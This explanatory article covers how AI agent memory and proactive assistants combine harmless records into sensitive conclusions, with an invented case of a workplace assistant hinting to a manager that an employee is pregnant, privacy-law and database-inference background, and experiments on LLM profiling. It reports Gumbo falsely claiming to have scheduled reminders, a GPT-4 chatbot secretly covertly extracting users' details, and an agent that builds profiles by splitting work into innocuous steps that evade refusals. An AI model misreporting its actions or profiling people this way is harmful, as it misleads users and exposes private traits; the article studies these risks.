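# AI Agent Memory and Sensitive Inference: When Combining Harmless Facts Invades Privacy

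## How an AI agent's memory works and what makes an agent proactive

AI agent memory is the store of facts about people that an AI system keeps outside the underlying model and reuses in later sessions. Sensitive inference means that such a system works out something private, such as an illness, a religious belief or a plan to resign, from records that do not mention it. Both occur in assistants that read people's chats, calendars, email and documents for months at a time. Each record may be harmless, and the person may have shared it gladly, yet together the records can support a conclusion about something the person has told nobody. A version of this problem has come up in American court cases about police tracking and in European data protection law's treatment of inferred data. The assistants are newer than these cases and laws, and arguments about them often depend on details of how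 they work.

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model takes in text and produces text, which can include requests to run a tool, such as a calendar search or a program that sends email. Surrounding software runs the tool and feeds the result back to the model, and the loop continues until the task is complete. This lets an agent read a mailbox, compare it with a calendar and send a message about the result, while a chatbot without tools can only answer.

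The model itself keeps nothing from one session to the next, because its weights, the numbers set during training, don't change when people talk to it. *Hypomnemata and the New Industrialization of Memory in GenAI* (Dobson, 2026) therefore treats the "memory" of commercial chatbots as a way of managing input. Software selects summaries of earlier conversations and inserts them beside the current prompt in the context window, the text that the model processes at one time. Dobson dates the feature to early 2025, with OpenAI's ChatGPT first among the large vendors. This matters for privacy because a company or user can in principle read, correct and delete a memory entry stored as text, whereas a fact that training has worked into a model's weights is very hard to find or remove.

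Some of that text is observation, meaning a fact that someone stated or a system logged. For example, "The user has a dentist's appointment on Thursday" is an observation when it copies a calendar entry. An inference is a conclusion about a person that goes beyond the observations it rests on. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a wedding invitation on a user's screen. The paper assigns a confidence of 1.0 to the statement that the user has an invitation, because the screen shows it, and 0.4 to the statement that the user needs to buy or rent a suit, which the screen doesn't mention.

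A memory system usually reaches its inferences in two steps. Extraction turns raw material, such as a chat transcript or an inbox, into short statements of fact. Synthesis then derives a new statement from several stored ones, and the user does not need to be present. Digital Applied's *ChatGPT ‘Dreaming V3’ Memory* (2026) describes a change that OpenAI began rolling out on 4 June 2026, in which a background process synthesises ChatGPT's memory automatically and replaces the earlier list of saved facts. On OpenAI's own test, factual recall rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 82.8%. That figure does not measure how often the synthesis goes beyond what the user told it.

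### The General User Model

Shaikh's team, mostly at Stanford University, calls its design a General User Model, or GUM. The team published the design with open-source code, so a reader can trace an inference from what the user types to the statement the system stores.

The GUM can use almost anything a computer can record. Small programs called Observers each watch one source. The Screen Observer takes a screenshot when the user types or clicks, and a vision-language model (one that accepts images as well as text) describes what changed and what the user was doing. A Notification Observer copies the text of the operating system's notifications. The paper's first author also exported weight-training logs and phone step counts as plain text and fed them in with no further preparation. The GUM inferred, with a confidence of 0.6, that the author was putting a paper deadline ahead of routine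 exercise. An audit module screens incoming material and tries to block what the user would not expect the system to record.

What passes the audit goes to the Propose module, where a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, writes a rationale and then a statement called a proposition. Given screenshots of someone switching between YouTube and Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers, the model wrote in its rationale that the user seemed distracted by an ice cream recipe video. Its proposition was that the user periodically views ice cream recipes while writing. The model then rates its confidence from 1 to 10, which the software rescales to between 0 and 1, and adds a decay score for how quickly the statement will become outdated. Some propositions only restate what was on the screen, and others guess at the user's needs, moods or habits.

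Next, the Retrieve module looks for older propositions that bear on the new one. A keyword-ranking method called BM25 gives each candidate a relevance score $r$, and the software discounts it for age:

$$\tilde r = r \cdot e^{-2\alpha \cdot \text{age}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the decay score and age is in days. With $\alpha = 0.1$ a week-old statement keeps about a quarter of its relevance; with $\alpha = 0.6$ it keeps almost none. (The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the scale. Its worked examples give the long-lived fact "is a Ph.D. student" the higher decay score, which under this formula would make it fade faster.) A further step penalises near-duplicates so that the results are varied, and a language model then labels each survivor identical, similar or unrelated to the new proposition.

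The Revise module builds a picture of a person from separate events. It gives the language model the old and new propositions, with the evidence for each, and the model rewrites them. In the team's example, the older proposition was that the user views ice cream recipes while writing, and the newer one was that the user had messaged recipes to a colleague during a meeting. Each had a confidence of 6 out of 10. The model revised them into a claim about the user's character, that the user "is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10.

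Contradictory evidence can also lower confidence in a proposition. If confidence falls to zero, the proposition stays in the store for transparency, but ordinary queries no longer return it. Users can open the list and edit, delete or add propositions.

To test whether the propositions were true, Shaikh and colleagues recruited 18 people, most through an academic institution, and had each feed 200 recent emails into a GUM. Each participant then judged the accuracy of 30 propositions about themselves, ten from the full system and ten from each of two reduced versions. Participants also ranked the three versions.

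| Version | Judged accurate | Brier score | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 76.15% (± 5.85) | 0.17 (± 0.03) | 0.618 |
| Without retrieval | 73.28% (± 4.42) | 0.36 (± 0.07) | 0.463 |
| Without retrieval or revision | 74.41% (± 7.81) | none | 0.420 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for true and 0 for false. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answered 0.5 would score 0.25.

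The three versions were surprisingly similar in accuracy, so even a language model that reads one email at a time, with no memory to consult, writes mostly true statements about the user. Retrieval and revision improved the confidence scores and produced statements that participants preferred. However, the full system's calibration score was hardly better than the roughly 0.18 that a forecaster would get by putting 0.76 on every proposition. Most of the remaining error came from underconfidence, and participants judged every proposition with the top confidence score to be accurate. Underconfidence is a sensible fault in an assistant, but it means that a GUM can hold many true statements marked as doubtful.

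Some failures were of a different kind. One participant's GUM treated a phishing email as evidence of the participant's own interests and gave the resulting proposition fairly high confidence. Other propositions named a participant's friends, so the memory held facts about people who had not taken part in the study.

### Deciding to speak without a request

A proactive agent decides by itself when to look, speak or act, without a request at that moment. Someone who asks an assistant for the time of a dentist's appointment has picked the moment and indicated which records matter, and will be the one to read the answer. Without a request, the agent has to decide whether to intervene at all, which stored context to use, and what to propose. Gumbo, an assistant that Shaikh's team built on top of the GUM, shows how software can make these decisions.

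Gumbo first chooses the context. Suppose the GUM has just added a proposition that the user is probably going to a friend's wedding in Chicago. Gumbo retrieves related propositions based on their relevance and how recent the underlying activity is. In the team's example, it finds that the user seems to own no formal wear, which the GUM inferred from visits to clothing sites, and that the user needs to budget, which the GUM inferred from checks of a bank account. The context for the wedding now includes information about the user's finances.

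The language model then receives the propositions and the observations behind them, and writes five suggestions, such as a search for cheap suit rentals in Chicago. For each suggestion, the model also estimates the probability $P$ that the user would find some value in it.

Whether to intervene comes last. The rule goes back to earlier work by Eric Horvitz, one of the paper's co-authors, on mixed-initiative interfaces, in which either the person or the program can take the lead. Let $B$ be the benefit of a useful suggestion, $C_{FP}$ the cost of interrupting for nothing, and $C_{FN}$ the cost of staying silent when the suggestion would have helped. Gumbo interrupts when the expected value of doing so is higher than that of silence:

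$$P \cdot B - (1-P) \cdot C_{FP} > -P \cdot C_{FN}$$

Rearranged, this becomes a threshold on the probability:

$$P > \frac{C_{FP}}{B + C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

For example, if the benefit of useful help is 6, the harm of a pointless interruption is 4 and the harm of a missed chance to help is 2, Gumbo offers help whenever it estimates more than a one-in-three chance that the help will be useful. It needs less evidence when the help seems more valuable.

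Older systems of this type needed someone to supply the benefits and drawbacks. Gumbo gets them by prompting the language model with the user's propositions, so the program that drew the inference also estimates the value of mentioning it. All the quantities in the formula concern the user, so if a suggestion rests on facts about a colleague or a relative, there is no term for how it might harm them.

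The rule alone let too many suggestions through because it is applied to each one separately, without counting those already on the screen, so the team added a limit of one per minute. Gumbo also starts work on its suggestions before the user has seen them, as long as the work has no irreversible effects. For example, it may look up suit rentals but may not order a suit. Outside tools such as web search stay off until the user turns them on. If the user gives a thumbs-down, Gumbo adds it to the GUM as another observation about the user.

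Five people ran Gumbo for five days. It watched their screens silently for the first 24 hours and made suggestions for the other four days. Participants judged 79% of the sampled propositions accurate. The Brier score was 0.28, which is worse than assigning every proposition a probability of 0.5, and the team again attributes the error to underconfidence. Participants rated a quarter of the suggestions 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale, and judged a further 20.69% to be on the right track but poorly executed. In one case Gumbo reported that it had scheduled reminders, though it had no access to a notification system. Two of the five participants wanted to keep it running afterwards.

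One participant singled out Gumbo's suggestion of a plan for moving house. Gumbo had worked out who the roommate was, what the two could afford, where they were going and that the participant was worried about the move, although half of the conversation with the roommate was not in English. Participants also marked as correct the propositions that one of them was unhappy at work and that another might be stressed by unread email. All five were acquaintances of the researchers, or acquaintances of acquaintances, so the trial does not show how often ordinary users would welcome such help. It does show that models anyone could download in 2025 were able to draw such conclusions from a few days of screen activity.

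### Dots, Muse and Personal Intelligence

By the autumn of 2026, agents of this type were consumer products. On 29 September, OpenAI launched dots, which *Introducing dots* describes as "always-on agents". Each dot works on a separate computer in the cloud, where it can browse the web, and plugins connect it to more than 4,000 apps (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). A user can reach the same dot through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams.

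OpenAI calls the background activity proactive research. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes the company as saying that when the user is not working with the dot, it "looks for ways to help in the background" by reading connected apps with read-only tools. *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) adds that dots can run scheduled checks between conversations. Read-only access prevents the dot from altering a calendar during this research, but does not limit what it may conclude from the calendar.

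One launch demonstration, described by Keverenge, involves all three decisions. A dot detects that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar, suggests two food deliveries with prices, and waits for approval before placing the order. On 2 December OpenAI extended dots to its cheaper Plus subscription worldwide. In further examples from its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot catches an unexpected rise in an internet bill, or finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper and prepares a refund request. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026), a reporter who had been sceptical of agents, describes setting up a dot, typing in nothing else, and beginning to receive notifications that she found impressive. She also reports that OpenAI is working on dots that join meetings and take notes.

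A dot starts with context from ChatGPT's memory and learns how its user likes to work, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. The Japanese edition of the launch page, OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), is more specific about what a dot keeps, listing the user's preferences, ways of thinking and expected standard of work. Users choose which apps to connect, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). They can also pause a dot, write rules that block particular actions or require approval for them, and follow its work in an activity view. In company workspaces on the Enterprise plan, dots have been available by default since 18 November unless an administrator opts out.

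Deletion is more complicated. ChatGPT users can read and correct a summary of what the system remembers, but OpenAI's help text warns that the summary may not include every detail that memory can draw on. The option "Don't mention this again" makes future references less likely but leaves the original source in place. Another option deletes the remembered information in the summary and turns memory off, but does not delete past chats. Rojas (2026), in *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation*, reports from OpenAI's help pages that a memory summary can remain for 30 days after the user deletes the conversation behind it. A user who wants to remove a fact therefore has to consider both the original record and anything the system has written based on it.

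OpenAI also says it has trained ChatGPT not to proactively remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asks. This covers what ChatGPT stores, but it does not directly address conclusions about health that a system might later draw from stored entries on other subjects.

Meta's Muse came out a few weeks before dots and, according to Keverenge, was similarly meant to act across users' apps and services. By the time dots launched, Muse was popular enough that *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor* (Capelouto, 2026) introduced dots as its rival. According to Reynar, Meta is one of several companies that have argued that an agent is only as useful as its knowledge of the business it serves. That argument gives every maker a reason to connect more sources.

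Google had added a related feature, Personal Intelligence, to its Gemini assistant in January 2026. It lets Gemini combine information from a person's Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search activity when it answers. The feature is off by default, and users choose which apps to connect and can disconnect them. Google said at launch that Gemini aims to avoid proactive assumptions about sensitive matters such as health, though it will discuss them if the user raises them. Unlike OpenAI's promise, which is about remembering, Google's extends to inference, but it is worded as an aim.

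### Maya's assistant

A personal dot works for the person who set it up, who usually also reads its messages. For employers, Reynar describes OpenAI's pilots of specialist dots, which a company sets up with their own identity, credentials and access to its systems, and workspace agents that can monitor Slack channels for a whole team. Such an agent holds facts about many people, and the person who receives its message may not be the person the message is about.

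In an invented example, Maya works for a company whose assistant reads calendars, chat and shared documents. The assistant records that she moved her Tuesday-morning meetings, declined a trip five months away, dropped out of a wine tasting, and asked to finish a handover by the end of February. All four records are observations, meaning things Maya did or said that the system logged.

The assistant messages Maya's manager without being asked about her, and suggests planning cover because Maya may be going on leave. This is unsolicited synthesis, the combination of stored observations into a new conclusion about a person when nobody asked for one. The assistant selected these four entries from everything it holds about the staff, decided to make a staffing suggestion, and judged it worth interrupting the manager. None of the four entries mentions leave, and the message gives no reason for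 the leave.

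## How harmless facts add up to a sensitive conclusion

The message about Maya will probably make her manager think of pregnancy, although it never mentions it. Tuesday mornings could be for antenatal appointments, pregnant people usually avoid wine, and a trip five months away and a handover due by the end of February would both fit a birth in early spring. The assistant created this hint through aggregation, which means combining separate facts about one person, so that together they can reveal more than any one of them does.

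Statisticians use "aggregation" to mean combining data about many people into totals and averages, which usually makes the data less sensitive. Privacy Patterns' *Increasing awareness of information aggregation* distinguishes this from combining records about one person, which it says can produce information that even that person doesn't have.

### Disclosure, memorisation and re-identification

Direct disclosure happens when someone passes on a record that states a secret, as the assistant would have done if it had forwarded a letter from Maya's clinic to her manager. The company could have prevented that by keeping the letter out of the assistant's reach. Aggregation can reveal the secret even if Maya never wrote it down or told anyone.

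Language models sometimes memorise passages of their training text in their weights and repeat them word for word. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, used GPT-4.1 to classify 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from eight leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. They put 48.4% of the papers under leaks of training data and 43.6% under exposure of chats through the provider. Only 5.8% dealt with attribute inference, which means deducing an unstated personal trait from other data, and 0.2% with gathering scattered public facts about someone. They think this is the wrong balance, because they consider word-for-word repetition from a model's main training run a small danger, though they worry more about further training on small private datasets. In Maya's case, the weights don't need to contain anything about her. They supply the general knowledge that pregnant people avoid alcohol, and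 the memory store supplies the four facts, so leaving Maya out of the training data would not have helped.

Re-identification attaches a name to one of many detailed records without names, whereas Maya's assistant has her name from the start but lacks the sensitive fact.

### Aggregation as a harm of its own

In *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, the law professor Solove (2005) catalogued the activities that cause privacy problems. Open Rights Group's summary of the article lists his four groups: information collection, information processing, information dissemination, and invasion. Aggregation is a form of processing. On this account, harm can begin when the holder of the data combines them, before anyone else has learned anything. Treating privacy as just secrecy would miss any such harm to Maya, because she declined the trip and asked for the handover openly.

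Solove's reason is that combining separate facts about a person may reveal things she didn't expect anyone to learn when she shared the facts. Maya knew that her team would see her decline a trip, but she had no reason to think about how that would look next to a wine tasting. In a post for his training company, TeachPrivacy (2024), Solove compares the effect to a Seurat painting, in which many dots form a picture. He adds that the problem is decades old and that AI has made it much worse.

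He also separates aggregation from identification. In a country full of checkpoints, people constantly have to prove who they are, even if nobody holds much information about them. A company may hold a lot of information about someone but rarely connect it with that person's daily life.

*Untangling Privacy* distinguishes losses of privacy from violations of it and challenges the usual view of aggregation and inference. Suppose a colleague at the next desk notices the same four things about Maya and guesses the same conclusion. Maya has lost some privacy, but few people would say that the colleague violated it, since noticing things is part of working beside someone. Solove's definition covers both the colleague and the assistant, so it describes a loss of privacy without settling whether anyone did wrong. The two differ in scale, because the colleague has to be present and curious, while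 the assistant holds similar entries on the whole staff. In a debate with María Angel and Ryan Calo, Solove (2026) defends his method against "essentialist" critics, arguing that a flexible list protects people better than a search for what privacy essentially is.

### The arithmetic of Maya's case

Bayes' rule shows how weak clues become a strong conclusion. It is easiest to apply to odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. Each new fact multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the fact is if the conclusion is true than if it is false:

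$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{fact} \mid \text{pregnant})}{P(\text{fact} \mid \text{not pregnant})}$$

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 4% of employees like Maya are pregnant at any time, so the odds that she is pregnant start at 4 to 96, or 1 to 24. Suppose also that three of the four facts are each three times as likely if she is pregnant as if she is not, and that the fourth, leaving the wine tasting, is twice as likely.

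| Fact | Likelihood ratio | Chance from this fact alone | Running chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved Tuesday-morning meetings | 3 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Declined a trip five months away | 3 | 11.1% | 27.3% |
| Dropped out of a wine tasting | 2 | 7.7% | 42.9% |
| Wants handover done by end of February | 3 | 11.1% | 69.2% |

Together, the facts multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 54. The odds become 54 to 24, or a chance of about 69%. No single fact would have raised the chance above 12%, so a manager who saw only one would have had little reason to suspect anything.

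The multiplication is valid only if the facts are independent, both among people who are pregnant and among people who aren't. Suppose Maya is taking a course that meets on Tuesday mornings and has its exams in the week of the trip, so the moved meetings and the declined trip have the same cause. If they always occur together, the declined trip adds no information once the assistant knows about the meetings, and one factor of 3 drops out. That leaves odds of 18 to 24, a chance of about 43%. If the assistant knew that the course fully explained both facts, both factors would drop out and the chance would be 20%. An assistant that has read Maya's work calendar but not her email to the college can't know about the course, and will count one cause twice.

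### Labels, deletion and wrong guesses

A filter that removed health data from the assistant's memory would keep the wine tasting entry, and rightly, since the entry alone reveals almost nothing about anyone's health. If Maya's colleagues already knew that she didn't drink, it would reveal nothing to them. The entry's sensitivity depends on the other entries and on what the reader already knows, so nobody can label it reliably in advance. *Data Is What Data Does* (Solove, 2024) makes a similar case against laws that give extra protection to listed categories of sensitive data. Most ordinary data support inferences about those categories, so a law that also covers such data can end up covering almost everything. Solove argues that the law should focus on harm and risk instead. That seems right for Maya, but it requires someone to estimate the risk of combinations that nobody has made yet,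 which is hard.

Deletion helps less than a user might expect. If Maya deletes the wine-tasting entry, the chance is still 53% (odds of 27 to 24). If she deletes one of the threefold facts instead, it is 43%. She would have to delete three of the four to get back below 12%, and she doesn't know which four the assistant used. Mireshghallah and Li note that users often can't remember everything they have told a chatbot. Even deleting all four does little if the assistant has already stored its conclusion as a separate entry.

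Maya cannot change the likelihood ratios, because they come from how other people behave. Ogbogu (2026) argues in *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* that, for language models in general, data about others can support sensitive inferences about any individual, and that rights to delete or correct data assume separate records that someone can find and change.

A conclusion that is 69% likely to be true will also be wrong nearly one time in three. Suppose 400 of 10,000 employees like Maya are pregnant, and all four facts are true of 54 of them and of 24 of the other 9,600. (These invented figures give the same ratio of 54.) The assistant would flag 78 people, be wrong about 24 of them, and miss 346 of the pregnant employees. It could send the manager the same message, that Maya may be going on leave, whether the probability was 43% or 69%.

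Those 24 people face a different harm, which Open Rights Group, quoting Solove, calls distortion. The term covers a false portrayal that changes how others perceive and judge someone. If Maya is only taking a course, her manager may still give her next project to somebody else. To correct the mistake, she would have to explain where she goes on Tuesdays, and perhaps that she is training for a different career. She may never get the chance, since nobody has told her about the message. Better accuracy would not remove the problem, because the assistant would then make more true guesses about the staff, including about people who wanted to keep the news to themselves.

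### Trackers in statistical databases

In the 1970s, computer scientists were studying a version of this problem in databases meant to answer questions about groups while hiding individuals' data. Denning and Schlorer call it the inference problem in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*. In their example, an electrical engineering department has only one female professor, so anyone who can get the total salary of all the professors and the total for the men can subtract to find hers.

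Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed in *The Tracker* (1979) that blocking queries that match too few people almost never keeps individual records private. Their sample database describes 12 university employees, including Dodd, the only female computer science professor. The system blocks queries that match fewer than two people or more than ten. (Without the upper limit, an attacker could find Dodd's salary by subtracting the total for everyone except her from the total for everyone.) The system still lets an attacker ask for the total salary of the five women, which is $90,000, and the total for the four women who are not computer science professors, which is $75,000. The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary.

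That attack uses a formula tailored to Dodd. A general tracker needs no such tailoring and works on the whole database. Let $n$ be the number of records and $k$ the smallest group the system will report on. A tracker is any group $T$ with between $2k$ and $n-2k$ members, and it gives the total $q$ for any group $C$ that is too small to ask about:

$$q(C) = q(C \cup T) + q(C \cup \bar{T}) - q(\text{everyone})$$

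Here $\bar{T}$ means everyone outside $T$. If $T$ is the men, the salary totals give $119,000 + $90,000 − $194,000 = $15,000. The first two totals together count Dodd twice and everyone else once, so subtracting the total for everyone leaves her salary. Trackers are easier to find when the people in the database are more varied, and that variety also makes the database useful for research. Denning and colleagues concluded that exact statistics about arbitrary groups are incompatible with complete secrecy about individuals.

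Both of the attacker's queries were permitted, so checking each one separately could not have caught the attack. *Secure Databases* (1979) raised a related objection, that access controls keep no history of the information they have already given out. Denning and Schlorer describe a system that did keep a history, Chin and Ozsoyoglu's "audit expert", which stored every answered sum query in a matrix and detected when a new one would expose somebody's exact value. It was practical for small databases but did not address approximate disclosure, which is what happens when an assistant is 69% sure about Maya.

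### Linking records to names

Removing names from a table doesn't make the people in it anonymous. In the 1990s a Massachusetts agency released medical data on about 135,000 state employees and their families, without names but with each patient's ZIP code, birth date and sex. Sweeney (2002), in *k-Anonymity*, describes buying the voter list for the city of Cambridge for $20 and matching it to the medical data on those three fields. The governor, William Weld, was one of six voters with his birth date. Three of the six were men, and Weld was the only one of those three in his ZIP code, so the match identified his medical records.

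Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, had estimated from the 1990 census that 87% of Americans were probably unique on those three fields. Golle's *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* put the figure at 63% using data from 2000. Sweeney also observed that how common each trait is doesn't, in general, predict how rare the combination is, so inspecting the columns one at a time would not have revealed the danger.

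Her remedy, k-anonymity, requires every combination of linkable values in a table to occur at least $k$ times. The publisher achieves this by making values coarser, for instance by giving only the year of birth and part of the ZIP code. But k-anonymity protects only one table at a time. According to *Data Protection’s Composition Problem*, combining two releases that each hide a person among 100 others can single that person out.

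### Differential privacy and adding up losses

*Data Protection's Composition Problem* uses an old puzzle to show how separate clues combine. A father tells a census taker that he has three daughters, that the product of their ages is 36 and the sum is 13, and that the oldest has a piano lesson. Only 1, 6, 6 and 2, 2, 9 fit the product and the sum. Because one daughter is the oldest, the ages must be 2, 2 and 9. In 2018, researchers used the same principle on the published tables of the 2010 US census. They reconstructed the exact sex, age, race, ethnicity and home block of 46% of the population, then matched the results to commercial databases and correctly identified 52 million people.

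Differential privacy limits how much a release can depend on any one person. Usually the publisher adds random noise to the results. A procedure $M$ satisfies it with parameter $\varepsilon$ if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one person's data, and any set of results $S$,

$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot P(M(D') \in S)$$

The ratio of the two probabilities is a likelihood ratio like those in Maya's calculation, so differential privacy limits how far a release can shift anyone's odds about Maya through her own data. If a second release has parameter $\varepsilon_2$, the two limits multiply to $e^{\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2}$. The privacy losses therefore add up, which is the basic composition rule.

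With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one release can multiply the odds by at most 1.11, and four releases can raise Maya's 4% chance to no more than 6%. After forty releases, the cap on the multiplier is $e^{4}$, or about 55, and the chance could be back at 69%. (More careful accounting gives a somewhat smaller total privacy loss.) Each release still reduces privacy, but the publisher can track the total loss and stop. The guarantee also covers only what depends on Maya's data. A noisy survey showing that pregnant employees skip wine tastings would come out much the same without her, and would still help someone guess whether she is pregnant.

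### Why free text is harder to protect than a table

These methods rely on features that a table has and an agent's memory usually lacks. Sweeney assumes that whoever publishes a table can identify the columns that might match outside data. Suppose Maya answered the wine-tasting invitation with "not for me until the summer". The message contains no diagnosis, date of birth or postcode to make less precise, but a reader could still learn a good deal from it.

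Sweeney also assumes that each row concerns one person, but a chat message can concern several. If a colleague writes that Maya looked tired and offers to cover her Tuesdays, the message contains facts about both of them. Differential privacy can limit the effect of Maya's data only after someone decides which data count as hers. If the message counts only as the colleague's, a limit on Maya's data does not cover it.

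An agent's answers are also harder to audit than a salary database's. Every answer from the database is a total, so an auditor can calculate which other totals follow from it. An agent answers in sentences, and what a reader can infer from them depends on what the reader already knows. Sweeney hoped to control the links to outside sources that a publisher could foresee, but a language model already has much of the relevant outside knowledge in its weights.

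Noise also makes an assistant's memory less useful. A salary total is still useful if it is slightly off, but a calendar entry that is wrong by three days makes someone miss an appointment. People want an assistant to remember Maya's Tuesday mornings and her February deadline exactly, and those are two of the four facts that led to the sensitive conclusion about her.

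## What inference experiments on models and agents have found

The 69% chance in Maya's case came from invented figures. Since 2023, researchers have measured how well language models draw such conclusions, using Reddit comments, public web pages and simulated users. Maya's assistant both drew a conclusion and revealed it, and experiments have tested each step. Some give a model a person's writing and ask it to infer traits the person never stated. Others give an agent a memory and an ordinary task, such as answering an email about a hotel booking, and check what its answer reveals.

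### Guessing traits from Reddit comments

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 an online comment complaining about an intersection where the writer always got stuck waiting for a "hook turn". The comment named no place, but GPT-4 deduced that the writer came from Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. As in Maya's case, the link came from the model's weights.

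To find out how often this works, the team sampled 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. The researchers spent about 112 hours reading the comments and labelling eight traits wherever they could: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, relationship status and income. They then gave each person's comments to nine language models and asked for three guesses per trait, best first.

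GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, matched the label on its first guess 85.5% of the time and within three guesses 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%), which had only 40 labels. Larger models did better. Meta's Llama 2 scored 51% with 7 billion parameters and 66% with 70 billion. The researchers estimated that the models cost about a hundredth as much as human readers and worked 240 times faster. The speed and low cost may matter more than the accuracy, because a patient person could always have worked out such things about one stranger but could not have done so for a million people.

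These figures measure agreement with the researchers' labels, which nobody checked with the Reddit users. If the researchers and GPT-4 both mistook a visitor to Houston for a resident, the guess counted as correct. The sample also favoured people who reveal personal details, because the comments came from 381 forums that the team considered likely to contain them, and the main results leave out labels that the researchers doubted. Many of the traits were easy to infer. On a difficulty scale from 1 to 5, the researchers rated 311 of the 1,184 labels a 1 and only 23 a 5.

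Some traits are also easier to guess by chance than others. Someone who guesses a person's sex without reading the text can be right about half the time, or more often if one sex dominates the sample. Location is a better test because the models had to name a place without a list of options. GPT-4 matched 86.2% of the location labels.

The team then ran the comments through a commercial anonymisation tool that removed names, places, organisations, dates and numbers. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell to about 55%, which is high for text without place names. Across the traits the tool covers, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% on the easiest labels but only from 69.2% to 61.5% on the hardest, though the comparison for the hardest rests on very few labels. The tool removed explicit statements of these traits but left indirect hints, as a health-data filter would with Maya's records.

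Staab and colleagues also tested a hostile chatbot by secretly instructing GPT-4 to find out where its conversation partner lived, along with their age and sex, while making friendly small talk. GPT-4 also played the partners, with instructions not to reveal this information. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guesses were right 59.2% of the time. Providers' safety training did little to stop the models from complying with any of these requests. Google's PaLM 2 models refused 10.7% of the profiling prompts, more than any other provider's, and some of those refusals were probably reactions to upsetting topics in the comments.

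### Agents that collect the clues themselves

Staab's team gave the models the text, but an agent with a search tool can find it on its own. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built IcebergExplorer, an agent that starts with a person's name and affiliation and searches the public web for everything else. They divide what it can find into three levels.

| Level of exposure | What it covers | Example |
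|---|---|---|
| Direct identifiable information | Facts that a keyword search finds already stated | An email address |
| Contextually inferred information | Facts that follow from a single source but do not appear in it | Melbourne, from the hook turn |
| Aggregated mosaic information | Conclusions that need several sources | A commuting route, from a workplace on LinkedIn and check-ins at a gym |

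One of the paper's examples shows how an agent could identify the owner of a pseudonymous account. The owner posts a masked screenshot of an acceptance email from a security conference and mentions that it is their first paper. In another post they praise the food near campus, and the platform displays their city, which has only one university. The agent searches the conference's public list of accepted papers for a first author from that university.

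Sixty people rated how invasive each level would feel, and their ratings rose from direct to inferred to mosaic information. They disagreed widely about whether looking into public information was an invasion.

IcebergExplorer works in a loop. A language model writes search queries, then scores each result for relevance, novelty and likely value before the agent pays to read the full page. From the pages that pass, the model extracts text, links and images, and it adds, updates or deletes facts in a profile. It then notes what is missing and what the facts imply together, and uses both in the next round. The design resembles the General User Model from Shaikh's team, except that it uses the public web and the person in the profile has not installed anything.

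The researchers tested it on 30 first authors from a computer science conference, who had agreed to take part, and checked the facts by hand.

| Method | Facts found per person | Facts accurate | Average time | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with web search and reasoning | 9.2 | 92.4% | 5 minutes | 0% |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4o | 70.3 | 92.4% | 5 minutes | 30% |
| IcebergExplorer with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.9 | 93.1% | 21 minutes | 3.3% |
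| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4.1 | 100.7 | 79.2% | 14 minutes | 3.3% |
| Human experts | 15.4 | 100% | 18 minutes | none |

A profile cost less than $3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper's abstract pairs that cost with a time of under ten minutes, but the Gemini runs took about twice as long. Even at the reported accuracy, Gemini's profiles would contain about seven false statements each, and GPT-4.1's about 21. The human experts found far less but made no mistakes.

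The headline accuracy combines all three levels and includes many facts about publications, prizes and online accounts. It therefore can't be used as the success rate for mosaic conclusions, which are the ones that matter for Maya. It also measures only whether the facts in the profile were true, not how much the agent missed.

To address the problem of unconfirmed labels, Chen and colleagues ran the agent, this time with GPT-4.1, on 30 volunteers from varied occupations, who checked every item about themselves. The agent found about 68 facts per person, and the volunteers confirmed 92.3% as accurate. For one volunteer, it combined café posts near a workplace in one city, weekend posts from another city and reviews of expensive restaurants to infer the weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth. The volunteer confirmed all of it and was shocked, because no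 single post contained any of it. However, the sample was small, and about half of the participants were scholars, who leave more public traces than most people.

Chen and colleagues also added an instruction telling the models to refuse tasks that invade privacy. It blocked no requests in almost every test, and the highest rate was 6.9%, at one stage with one model. Each stage looks like clerical work, such as scoring a search result or extracting text from a page, so no single request looks like an attempt to profile someone. The attacker's two salary queries in Denning's database also worked because neither looked like an invasion of privacy on its own.

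### Stored facts that do not suit the task

In those experiments, somebody wanted a profile, but an agent with memory is usually asked for something else, and the danger is that stored facts end up in the result. Mireshghallah and colleagues released CIMemories, a benchmark (a fixed set of test cases) for this problem, in 2025. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), the benchmark puts the traits of invented people in a model's memory and gives the model tasks such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord. Labels mark whether sharing each trait would be appropriate for each task. Someone's medical history, for example, does not belong in a loan application.

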